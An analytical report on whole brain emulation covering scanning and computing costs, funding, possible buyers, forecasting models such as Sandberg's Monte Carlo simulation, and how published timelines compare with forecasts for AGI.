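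Dalrymple called the plan the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited money. Technicians would expand the brain tissue, trace its wiring and label its membrane proteins, which determine how each synapse and patch of membrane responds. To learn what the labels mean, researchers would grow organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue, and record their activity. They would then slice and image the organoids and train a model to predict the activity from the images.

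He estimated the imaging cost during the conversation:

- Expanding a central nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres of gel.
- A light-sheet microscope covers about 10^−14 cubic metres per second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds.
- Finishing in ten years requires about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

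X-rays from a particle accelerator might cut this to $3 billion if engineers can speed up X-ray imaging tenfold. X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein, so the method would work only if researchers could predict the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses. Dalrymple thought it about 70% likely that membrane proteins would be an obstacle, and 30% likely that glia would be. Nectome's founder had been far more optimistic at the workshop, suggesting that a scan of every synapse was feasible within a year for less than $100 million.

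Sandberg had a different worry, that neuroscientists might never connect experiments, scans and simulations tightly enough to learn from their mistakes, and might just keep adjusting parameters until bad models fitted the data. The history of worm models makes this plausible. Dalrymple answered that organoids would allow fast, repeated tests on tissue small enough to record completely, though he knew of nobody trying to emulate one at the time. Organoids also don't do anything that would show whether a model had captured a memory or a skill.

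Even if the plan succeeded technically, the uploads might be poor researchers. The participants did not settle whether an upload would be like H.M., a patient who lost the ability to form new memories. One reader pointed out that Dalrymple's case for leaving out slow chemistry rests on how quickly people react, whereas most of the thinking that matters takes longer than five minutes. A safety researcher has to read new results, change their mind and remember why, so an upload doing this work would need working plasticity. Scientists understand the rules of plasticity less well than any other part of the project.

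An emulation also might not be very fast. On chips like today's, it could run at perhaps five times real time at best, so one expensive upload would do the work of a handful of colleagues. For $120 billion, a funder could instead employ 30,000 people for ten years at $200 an hour. Emulation is the better investment only if a few people are so much better than everyone else that no number of ordinary researchers can replace them.

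A stronger argument for emulations is that they might be easier to trust than other AI systems. Sandberg observed that human minds usually fail in ways that people recognise. Thiergart and Dalrymple both preferred a structural copy of the brain to an AI system trained to predict neural activity, because the trained system might match the brain's outputs during training and then behave unpredictably in new situations. However, only a faithful copy would have these advantages. An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might reason well for a day and become paranoid within a month, and checking for this would take time that the plan's supporters may not have. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy, because it would be living in conditions that nobody has lived in before.

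### A working example of human values

A less demanding proposal is to study an emulation instead of putting it to work. Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to make software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". If that is right, AI developers might learn from an emulation what human values are and how a mind applies them to new cases.

An emulation would compete with living people, whom researchers can interview, survey and observe for very little money, and with language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of human moral argument. It would still offer something new, because researchers could return it to the same state and present the same dilemma in different ways, without the first answer influencing the second. They could also look inside it to see what produced the answer.

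Looking inside an emulation would help developers only if they could interpret what they found. The prize for decoding a single memory is still unclaimed, so reading someone's values from their synapses is a long way off. One person's values also don't represent humanity's, so a developer would want to emulate many people from different cultures and would have to pay for a scan of each. Rerunning the same emulation may also mean putting a conscious person through the same dilemma hundreds of times. The buyer would probably be a government or a safety-minded AI company, and it would need few emulations by the standards of an ordinary market.

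### Jobs that require a human

Law and custom reserve some roles for people. Courts need human jurors, and some patients want a human therapist even if a program gives equally good advice. If AI took over most other work, roles like these might make up a large share of the remaining jobs.

Emulations would still be poorly suited to jobs where the law or a patient requires a human. A juror needs legal standing and accountability, and an emulation would have neither unless a legislature granted them. That legislature might also grant emulations wages, rest and protection against shutdown, all of which would raise their price. A patient who objects to talking to software may object to an emulation too. Living people already satisfy both the law and the patient, at a small fraction of the cost.

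The exceptions are roles that call for one particular person. A company might pay to keep its founder's judgement, or a studio to keep an actor. Like people who pay for survival, these buyers want a specific person, but they may accept a less faithful copy. A program trained on the founder's letters and meetings would be much cheaper than an emulation and might satisfy the board.

### How demand could grow

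Survival through emulation could become a mass market if prices fell far enough. *Questioning assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares revival with genome sequencing, which would have seemed almost inconceivable a century ago and now costs $200. It suggests that $200 invested for long enough might pay for a revival. But a genome has about three billion letters and a scan of a human brain has 10^21 voxels, so the comparison shows little more than that prices can fall a long way over a century.

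The price of a year of emulated life must fall 7,000-fold to reach $50,000, which would take 22 years if chips improve 1.5-fold a year and 28 years at 1.37-fold. The scan is harder to make affordable. Its $4 billion target price covers 16,000 microscopes used for one year. If each microscope lasted five years and scanned more brains, the equipment cost per brain would fall to $800 million. Sandberg suggested that each doubling of production might cut a microscope's price by 20%, so the last of 600,000 would cost 1.4% as much as the first. A saving that large would bring the equipment cost to about $12 million per brain, before wages. That is nearly fifty times Nectome's fee and beyond most people's means, though a wealthy family could pay it.

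Harms calculates that a purpose-built cold store might keep each preserved person for $10 a year, so a customer who dies in the 2030s could remain a potential buyer for a century. Demand might therefore build up long before anyone can supply emulations, although with fewer than 50 preservations a year it is building up very slowly.

A ban or long pause on other advanced AI would remove the cheapest competitor to emulations, though living people would still cost less than emulations at current chip rents. But a ban might also lower those rents, because AI companies would need far fewer chips. Suppose the owners of idle chips charged little more than the price of electricity. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatts, or perhaps 1.4 with cooling and the rest of the server, so its electricity would cost 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 20,000-chip emulation would then cost about $2,800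 an hour, or $560 per hour of thought at five times real time. A senior professional costs $200 an hour, but somebody might well pay $560 for extra copies of an exceptional scientist.

This would require a ban that stopped AI but left the chips running and emulation legal. Governments worried enough to ban one kind of powerful machine intelligence might well ban the other. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for AI safety even in principle, and a 10% chance of a suitable moratorium if they are, or 1% for both together. These estimates are little more than hunches, and they concern safety rather than ordinary work.

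The first emulation may not need a market. A very rich person who was dying could pay for one, and a government might do so for prestige or to preserve a particular scientist. This possibility is the biggest weakness of forecasts that rely on weak demand, since a single buyer with $10 billion would matter more than a thousand with $250,000 each. That buyer would also lower the cost for later customers, who could reuse most of what it had paid to learn about how synapses change.

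### What people spend now

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the aims of brain emulation. Adding people in the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software brings the total to no more than about 5,000. Carboncopies alone has nearly 100 team members. The 2026 memo puts funding for emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Split among 500 people, $20 million would be only $40,000 each, so many of them must have other income or grants for related work.

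The sums spent on emulation so far are small. The 2023 workshop gave its three winning projects $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. One of the three funders of the 2025 report on the state of the field was a company owned by Schons, who helped write the report, according to Schons's own page about the project. Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, raised $3.5 million in a seed round led by Protocol Labs, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors. The title of Eon's website, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, describes a purpose rather than a product that anyone can buy.

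Neighbouring fields receive far more money than emulation does. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing for 31 companies that make brain-computer interfaces, devices that let a brain exchange signals with a machine. One of them, Science Corporation, announced a $400 million funding round in November 2026, more than a hundred times Eon's seed money. Public programmes, such as the $150 million NIH connectome programme, also pay for some of the work that emulation needs, though emulation is not their goal. In Europe, SpiNNcloud, which builds brain-inspired computers, secured €10 million in 2025 and is contributing to the EBRAINS 2.0 research project, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*.

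Nectome is closer to selling something, though it has little money. Harms believes it was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year and had about $750,000 in the bank at the start of 2026. He estimates it would need about eleven human customers a year at full price to cover the costs of a full business. Its first commercial sale was the preservation of a dog. Song told Harms that preserving two dogs a month would keep the company viable. At about $50,000 each, they would bring in $1.2 million a year.

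## How hardware, scanning, modelling and funding combine into a forecast

An emulation needs a computer that somebody can afford, a scan of a brain, and a model of how its neurons behave and change. It can't run until the last of these is ready, and then its makers have to test it. The date of the first emulation is therefore

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_modelling) + T_testing

where "max" picks out the latest of the three dates. Faster progress on an input that isn't last makes no difference to T.

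### Why uncertainty makes the date later

Suppose the best guesses are 10 years for computing, 15 for scanning and 20 for modelling, and that each is equally likely to arrive on time, ten years early or ten years late, independently of the others. Across the 27 equally likely combinations, the last of the three arrives after an average of 23.3 years, rather than the 20 years that the best guesses alone would suggest. Testing would add to either figure.

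The average is above 20 because a late input delays emulation more than an early one speeds it up. If modelling takes 30 years, so does emulation. If modelling takes only 10, emulation usually still has to wait for a scan or a computer, and takes 18 years on average. The effect is stronger when the guesses for the three inputs are close together. If each input has an independent, even chance of being ready by 2045, the chance that all three are ready is one in eight. The effect is weaker when a single cause, such as a shortage of money, delays all three.

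Computing comes last in only two of the 27 combinations. If it arrived ten years sooner in all 27, the average forecast would move about seven months earlier, compared with four years if modelling arrived ten years sooner. Cheaper chips would bring emulation much closer only if computing were the last to arrive.

### Sandberg's simulated futures

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran a much larger version of this calculation. He picked a random value for each unknown, calculated when the last input would arrive, and repeated this 100,000 times by computer.

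| Unknown | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on about level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, give or take one level |
| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale |
| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to historical data |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
| Years from then to a working scan | Normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, negative values made positive |
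| Years from then to a working model | A broader distribution, with standard deviation 30 |

Level 5 tracks ion channels and voltages in parts of each cell. To project computing power, Sandberg drew random samples from a historical dataset and fitted an S-shaped curve to each, because physical limits must eventually slow growth. In a given scenario, the hardware is ready once the budget is large enough to buy the computing power to run one brain in real time at the chosen level.

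In 20% of the scenarios, computing levelled off too early and emulation never arrived. Among the rest, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, modelling in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg writes that other datasets and curves don't change his conclusions drastically. His own results suggest otherwise.

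| Hardware assumption | Median date | Middle half of dates | Computing comes last | Emulation never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curves, main dataset | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 20% |
| S-curves, older dataset | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | In most cases | No cases |

Assuming steady exponential growth instead of S-curves delays the median by 51 years, even though it sounds more optimistic. The exponential follows the slow long-run trend, while the S-curves reflect the faster growth after 2000 and extend it for decades before they flatten. For 2100, the S-curves' 90% range for computing power per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar would buy more computing than 200 kilograms of matter could do at the physical limit that Sandberg cites.

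Sandberg may also have made an error in the units. He says emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than 10^27 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he equates roughly with tracking proteins. But the roadmap's figure for that level is 10^26 FLOP/s, or about 10^20 MIPS. Either he mislabelled the units or his program set the computing requirement millions of times too high. If the program is wrong, computing arrives far too late in his model and is too often the last requirement to be met.

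More recent estimates support the same conclusion. The roadmap's level 5 needs 10^22 FLOP/s, whereas an event-driven version of the moderately detailed model, with learning, needs about 6 × 10^17. Sandberg also counted only processing, because he expected storage to be sufficient many years earlier, but memory is the tighter limit on today's AI chips.

Scanning is probably the last requirement to be met more often than his 8% suggests. His model leaves out the cost of the scan, and even the $4 billion target for expansion microscopy is four times his largest computer budget. It also leaves out testing and how better scans would help neuroscience. He describes the results as mostly a combination of his own guesses, and they are more useful for showing how the inputs interact than for picking a year.

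### The roadmap's hardware dates and today's machines

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a $1 million supercomputer would be fast enough to emulate a human brain in 2019 at level 4, in 2033 at level 5 and in 2044 at level 6. These dates imply that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold about every 3.6 years. At that pace, a $1 billion supercomputer would be fast enough about eleven years earlier.

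| Level | FLOP/s | Date for $1 million | Implied date for $1 billion | H100s needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2008 | 15,000 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10^22 | 2033 | 2022 | 150 million |
| 6: small molecules as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2033 | 150 billion |

Computing has fallen well behind this schedule. In 2026, $1 million rents about 57 H100s for a year. Their ordinary circuits can do 3.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and level 4 needs about 260 times as much. Even if an emulation could use the chips' tensor cores, they would be 17 times too slow. A $1 billion project could in theory run level 4 comfortably, but level 5 would need 2,600 times as much computing power as it could rent. All the world's AI chips together would provide about a third of what level 5 needs.

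The roadmap's requirements for level 4 are 10^18 FLOP/s and 8 petabytes of storage. El Capitan is fast enough but has only 5.4 petabytes of memory. The part of LineShine that ran the human-scale simulation of 2026 meets both requirements, with about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 10.6 petabytes. But brain simulations run far below peak speed, so it might still not be able to run a real brain's wiring at a useful speed.

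Hardware capable of emulating a mouse brain has existed for some time. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the requirement at one to two terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 petaFLOPS. About 75 to 150 H100s could supply that computing power, for $150 to $300 an hour. Scanning or modelling will almost certainly be the last requirement to be met.

When a human emulation becomes affordable depends on who is paying. A learning emulation without pruning needs about 44,000 H100s, which cost $770 million a year to rent. That is just within Sandberg's largest budget. The middle budget in his model, about $32 million, would rent the same chips for only two weeks. For it to cover a year, the price of computing must fall 24-fold, which would take eight years at 1.5-fold a year or ten years at 1.37-fold. At those rates, an employer who wants emulated labour at $200 an hour would have to wait 15 to 19 years.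 Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting the first emulation or one that an employer could afford as a worker.

### Few copies or many

The order in which the technologies arrive also affects what happens once emulation works. If computing power comes last, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because scientists will have emulated smaller animals while waiting for computers powerful enough to emulate a human brain. The first human emulations will then be few, expensive and probably slow.

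If modelling comes last, the necessary chips may already be cheap. A breakthrough could then lead to many emulations at once, perhaps after decades in which most people had dismissed the field. If scanning comes last, many emulations are also possible, but they may all be copies of the few people whose brains have been scanned. Hanson and Bostrom have made similar arguments about why it matters which technology arrives last.

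Spare computing power of this kind is called a hardware overhang. Sandberg measures it by how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one arrives. If computing comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the budgets in his model run from $1 million to $1 billion. If scanning or modelling comes last, it can be much larger. The top quarter of his scenarios reached several billion, and the top tenth reached 10^16. The extreme cases depend on the S-curves at their steepest. Sandberg compares these cases to a scenario that he and Carl Shulman described in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), but he is unsure how plausible they are.

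On today's chips, a pruned emulation costs about $350 million a year to run, so $1 million a year pays for only 0.003 of one. The table shows how that fraction would change if chip prices kept falling at the two rates used above.

| If the first emulation arrives in | Emulations per $1 million a year, at 1.37-fold | At 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2035 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2045 | 1.1 | 6 |
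| 2055 | 26 | 365 |

Without pruning, all of these numbers fall by a little more than half.

There is no overhang yet by this measure, but there is one in the sense that the world's AI chips could already hold around 2,300 pruned emulations if governments requisitioned every chip. The longer scanning and modelling take, the larger the overhang grows, and by the 2050s an investor could afford many copies of one person. Sandberg adds that a large overhang might allow very fast emulations, though on chips like today's it would mostly allow a larger number of emulations.

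A sudden breakthrough in human emulation seems less likely than Sandberg's account implies. It would require a suitable human scan before anyone knew how to use it. Few funders would pay billions of dollars for such a scan before a mouse emulation had worked, because nobody can repeat a flawed scan. The human scan will therefore probably come after successful modelling in mice. That would give the world some years of warning, but it would also make the forecast later, because the human scan would add to the modelling time instead of overlapping with it.

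### Who pays for each input

AI companies pay for better chips, so emulation researchers don't have to. Schons leaves hardware off his list of projects that need funding because he expects it to improve anyway. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to fund scans of whole human brains or research into the rules by which human synapses change.

Weak demand for emulations therefore delays scanning and modelling far more than computing. In Sandberg's model, weak demand would mean a later start to serious research. If that research starts ten years later, scanning and modelling both arrive ten years later, but the date for computing stays the same.

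If spending on emulation stays at about $25 million a year, in line with the low tens of millions it receives now, a first mouse connectome at $250 million would use up ten years of funding, and a $4 billion human scan 160 years. In the same ten years, the price of computing would fall by a factor of 23 to 58 without any contribution from the field. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a three-page summary of the report, likewise identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

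AI spending does help with one part of the scan. In 2022, tracing the neurons in a mouse brain would have taken 1,000 GPUs 226 years, according to Schons. Better software and faster chips have cut that time to one or two years, which would cost $18 million to $35 million at today's H100 rental prices. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so tracing it the same way would cost $42 billion to $84 billion.

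That is more than the microscopes would cost in the hopeful expansion-microscopy case, although *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats tracing as a small expense by comparison. If software became another ten to a hundred times more efficient, as Payne of E11 Bio expects, tracing would cost between $0.4 billion and $8 billion. Cheaper chips could bring a human emulation forward even if scanning is the last input to be ready, because they make part of the scan cheaper.

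Success could also attract funding. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, flies and young fish, partly because a validated emulation of one of them would help justify spending on mammals. Schons suggests honeybees and mosquitoes as later targets, since bees pollinate crops and mosquitoes spread malaria. An insect model that helped farmers or saved lives could bring in funders who aren't interested in mind uploading.

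### What larger budgets would change

Zanichelli and colleagues released a cost calculator, the Guesstimator, with their report. Users choose an animal and an imaging method, and the calculator breaks down the costs. Anyone can check the formulas or propose different inputs. Schons also describes a budget template for mouse connectomes, which assumes a five-year project with $50 million of microscopes and 1,000 H100s.

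Schons's estimates put the cost of the first mouse connectome at $200 million to $300 million with nearly automatic proofreading, and each further one at $50 million to $75 million. The first costs much more because it includes the equipment. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 Bio expects to deliver a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million once its tools are complete.

In an article for Asimov Press, Schons multiplies the mouse costs by about 1,000 for a human, which gives around $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for later ones. Based on brain volume, the multiplier should be 2,400. In the same article, Schons puts the total cost of the first human emulation at tens of billions of dollars, and so must assume that scanning will become much cheaper first.

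Before anyone starts on a human, Schons wants results from three research programmes.

| Programme | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful emulation of an insect or young fish | About $100 million | 3–8 years |
| Tracing neurons without human proofreaders | $5–50 million | 3–5 years |
| Testing whether a neuron's structure predicts its activity | $50–100 million | 2–10 years |

Together they would cost $155 million to $250 million. At $25 million a year, the field could pay for them in six to ten years if it did nothing else. If a funder paid for them all at once, they would take as long as the slowest one, between 3 and 10 years. If researchers had to run them one after another, they would take between 8 and 23 years. A few hundred million dollars could therefore save a decade or more at this stage.

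However, the $100 million estimate for the insect leaves out some of the work. It covers 50 whole-brain recordings with matching connectomes ($75 million), a separate connectome with molecular labels ($1 million), a virtual body ($10 million) and a reserve of $15 million. Schons gives no figure for working out how connections grow and disappear, or how neuromodulators interact, because he considers both too uncertain to guess. An emulation that learns depends on both, so the stated budget may pay only for a fly emulation that cannot learn.

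After these programmes, Schons expects a mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion. At $25 million a year, that would take forty years to fund, and a human emulation would cost at least ten times more. Weak demand would therefore cause the most delay after the early research has succeeded.

### What money can't shorten

Some steps take a fixed time at any budget. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the remaining work would take with about $10 billion of equipment and AI good enough to do all the software and experimental design:

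- Learning how neurons change takes 3 to 12 months, because researchers have to grow at least two batches of neurons.
- Testing the method on mice takes 2 to 4 months, or longer if the first attempt fails.
- Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the human brain takes 2 to 4 months.

Each step depends on the one before, so the times add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, slightly less than the 7 months its own shortest estimates add up to. This is a minimum that rests on very favourable assumptions and leaves out any tests on monkeys, which a cautious team would probably want before destroying a human brain.

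Checking that an emulation stays sane also takes time. An emulation needs a full year to live through a year at real time, or about ten weeks at five times that speed. Running more copies would show how often something goes wrong within the period tested, but wouldn't reveal problems that take longer to appear.

A sudden $1 billion, which the memo puts at 10 to 50 times the field's annual funding, would be hard to spend well. Laboratories need years to hire and train people, so the memo predicts almost no benefit within five years. Early money could also pay for the wrong data. A mouse connectome made now might lack the molecular labels that a working model needs, and nobody can know which labels those are until the modelling is further along.

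Modelling is the hardest input to put a date on. Sandberg gave it the widest spread because researchers can't tell which past projects it resembles until they have done much of the work. The direct approach is to record every neuron in a mouse's brain. Asimov Press estimates that this would take 14 billion measurements per second, while the best recordings so far make about two million, or 7,000 times fewer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* reports that recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, the gap would take about 55 years to close.

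Researchers could avoid most of that wait if they learned to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry. Schons considers this the most promising route for large brains, but calls it speculative and unproven. Some evidence for it comes from mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse predicts its strength. Nobody has shown that it works across brain regions or between individuals. If this approach fails, a faithful mouse emulation could be half a century away, however cheap chips and scans become.

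## Published dates, and what they mean if other AI comes first

Published dates for the first human brain emulation run from 2019 to about 2125. The forecasters have different achievements in mind, and few say whether they expect AI to be doing the research by then. Many AI forecasters now expect AGI within a few years. If they are right, the date of the first emulation will depend mostly on whether anyone wants to build one and how long it takes with AGI's help.

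### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 as an attempt to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union started the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

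The ten years passed without a simulated human brain. According to Schons, the Blue Brain Project produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Its partial models of the rat brain reached 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's neurons and 0.005% of a human's. The modellers also had to guess at much of the wiring.

On the loosest reading, Markram's prediction was off by only a few years, since in 2022 Lu and colleagues described a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. But their program drew individual connections at random and couldn't learn, so the promise remains unmet by any stricter standard. Money and computers had arrived roughly on schedule, but the data about real brains had not. Alstott (2014) warned of this kind of mistake in *Will We Hit a Wall?*. Most forecasts consider only some of the technologies that emulation needs,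 so they can miss a slow one that delays the rest.

### Dates from people who work on emulation

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether engineers could run a human brain on a computer by 2063 with its thoughts, feelings, memories and skills intact. They thought the two biggest uncertainties were whether anyone would develop tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They drew four scenarios from these uncertainties, and in the one they judged most likely, emulation arrives by then and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

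Daniel Eth has since become much more pessimistic. In a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a play-money betting market set up by Harlan Stewart, he gives emulation about a 3% chance of arriving before any other kind of AGI. Neurons didn't evolve to be easy to understand, so they probably affect one another through many side channels. For emulation to come first, modellers would have to find and check all of these before anyone else used the same knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI. Eth puts the chance that emulation comes first and by 2053 at 1%, and the chance of AGI by 2053 at about 60%. His chance of an emulation by then, if there is no AGI, is therefore 1% divided by 40%, or 2.5%. The market stood at 38%, though very few people had traded in it.

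Schons gives the most detailed recent estimate, in an article for Asimov Press. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or young fish could be ready between about 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The costs could easily be ten times higher.

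Schons has in mind a generic human brain, built from many people's data. Copying one person's memories and personality would be a further step, which he doesn't date. He lists changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include, so the 2026 memo's view that his human emulation would also be frozen seems unfair to his stated aim. But his budget leaves out the cost of learning how those changes work, so the first emulations on his schedule might well be frozen in practice.

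Others have given earlier dates. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Nectome's founder discussed uploading a human brain within five years, partly because the type of AI model that had mastered language might also learn the structure of brains. That 2028 date now looks unachievable, as nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain. Dalrymple thought his plan, which *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses, might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding.

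Isaak Freeman, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field, is also optimistic. According to Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?*, he estimates that about 50,000 H100s could emulate a human brain in less than ten years, but that the whole project would take 10 to 25 years and $5 billion to $50 billion. The article's hardware figures are inconsistent, because it gives a requirement of 600 exaFLOP/s and 70 petabytes of memory, while 50,000 H100s have about 3.4 exaFLOP/s on their ordinary circuits and 4 petabytes of memory. The chip count may belong to a simpler neuron model. His longer range runs from the mid-2030s to about 2050 and overlaps with Schons's date.

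### What neuroscientists expect

Most neuroscientists don't work on emulation, and they expect it much later. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024. Of the respondents, 33 came from a list of experts on how brains store memories, and 279 were named on work presented at a computational neuroscience conference. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. The table shows the median years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of at least one member of each species would exist.

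| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years in which 2095 was followed by 2125, 2150 and 2200. Anyone whose best guess lay between 2110 and 2137 would have rounded it to 2125.

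Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the conference group replied, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. The invitation described the survey only as one about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part. It is less clear how much thought respondents gave to the dates. The median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Yet respondents gave a median probability of only 62% that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories, given a complete map of its brain and recordings from the same brain's cells. These answers are hard to reconcile, since emulation can't be more likely to happen than to be possible, though some respondents may have imagined making emulations another way.

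The neuroscientists disagree with Schons even about the smallest animals. Their median date for a worm is 2045, more than ten years after he thinks a faithful fly emulation could be ready. Funding may explain part of the gap, because his estimate assumes a project costing around $100 million and the survey question assumed nothing about funding. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* also says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. If a well-funded project hasn't produced such an emulation by the mid-2030s, Schons's later dates will look much too early.

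### Betting and forecasting sites

As of October 2025, the median forecast for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, was November 2073, based on forecasts from 173 people. Smaller groups answered two related questions. They expected an hour of the first emulation's subjective time to cost $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000. If an emulation succeeds by 2100, they expected 93,700 people to be uploaded in the busiest five-year period, with a range from 649 to 17 million. That is about 19,000 people a year, compared with fewer than 50 whose brains companies now preserve each year, but it is still a very small fraction of the number who die.

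The play-money market *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* gave an 80% chance, but it resolves "yes" only if more than three-quarters of philosophers of mind agree that an emulated person's identity has survived. Philosophers could easily fail to agree even if the technology worked perfectly, so 80% seems far too high. The estimate also appears to come from only a handful of traders.

| Forecast | What would count as success | Date |
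|---|---|---|
| Markram | A simulated human brain | 2019 |
| Nectome's founder | An uploaded human brain | 2028 |
| Freeman, according to Machine Heart | A digital human that behaves naturally in a virtual body | Mid-2030s to about 2050 |
| Dalrymple | Human uploads, with unlimited money | Possibly before 2040 |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | A generic human brain | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
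| Eth and colleagues | Thoughts, feelings, memories and skills intact | By 2063 |
| Sandberg's model | One human brain running in real time | 2064 |
| Metaculus | A human brain emulated in full | 2073 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | About 2125 |

Most of the early dates come from people planning or promoting a project. They know the techniques best but have the most reason to be hopeful.

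### Beside the forecasts for AGI

The dates for AGI are much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its forecasters expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more cautious, predicting AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even 20 years would be slightly sooner than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

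Forecasters therefore give emulation almost no chance of coming first. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* asks whether a working, lasting and sane emulated human will arrive before any other digital system that can match most human mental abilities. The forecast stood at 1%, close to Eth's 3%.

If AGI does come first, most of the dates in the table stop being useful as forecasts. Suppose AGI arrives in year A, emulation would follow D years later with its help, and emulation would have arrived in year E without it. The first emulation then arrives in the earlier of E and A + D. If AGI arrives in 2028 and emulation takes another ten years, the first emulation arrives in 2038, whether it would have arrived in 2049 or 2125 without AGI. The long-running disagreement about E matters only if AGI comes late, if governments stop it, or if D turns out to be several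 decades.

AI is already speeding up some research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

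All of this evidence concerns AI research, where an agent can run experiments entirely on a computer. Emulation needs people or robots to prepare tissue and grow cells. Schons doubts that AI's gains in particular tasks will multiply across a project with dozens of interdependent steps. Suppose the path to a human emulation would take 22 years, half of it spent on laboratory work. If AI did the other half ten times faster, the total would fall to about 12 years, and if AI did it a hundred times faster, to just over 11. To save more time, AI would have to find ways of doing fewer experiments, or somebody would have to pay for more of them to run at once.

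### How soon emulation could follow AGI

The 2026 memo estimates that the remaining work would take 7 to 20 months if superintelligent AI did all the thinking and a funder provided about $10 billion of equipment. The author suggests that more than a year is realistic even then, and concludes that emulation could follow AGI by several years, but probably not by several months.

The time needed to learn how neurons change depends on how well molecular simulations work. In the best case, researchers derive the rules mainly from simulations, use one batch of laboratory-grown neurons to settle what the simulations can't, and check the results on a second. That takes three to six months. If the simulations aren't good enough, researchers need three or four batches and six to twelve months.

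They then have to test the method on at least one mouse. If the emulation fails because the stains missed an important protein, the team has to change the method and scan another mouse, which takes weeks.

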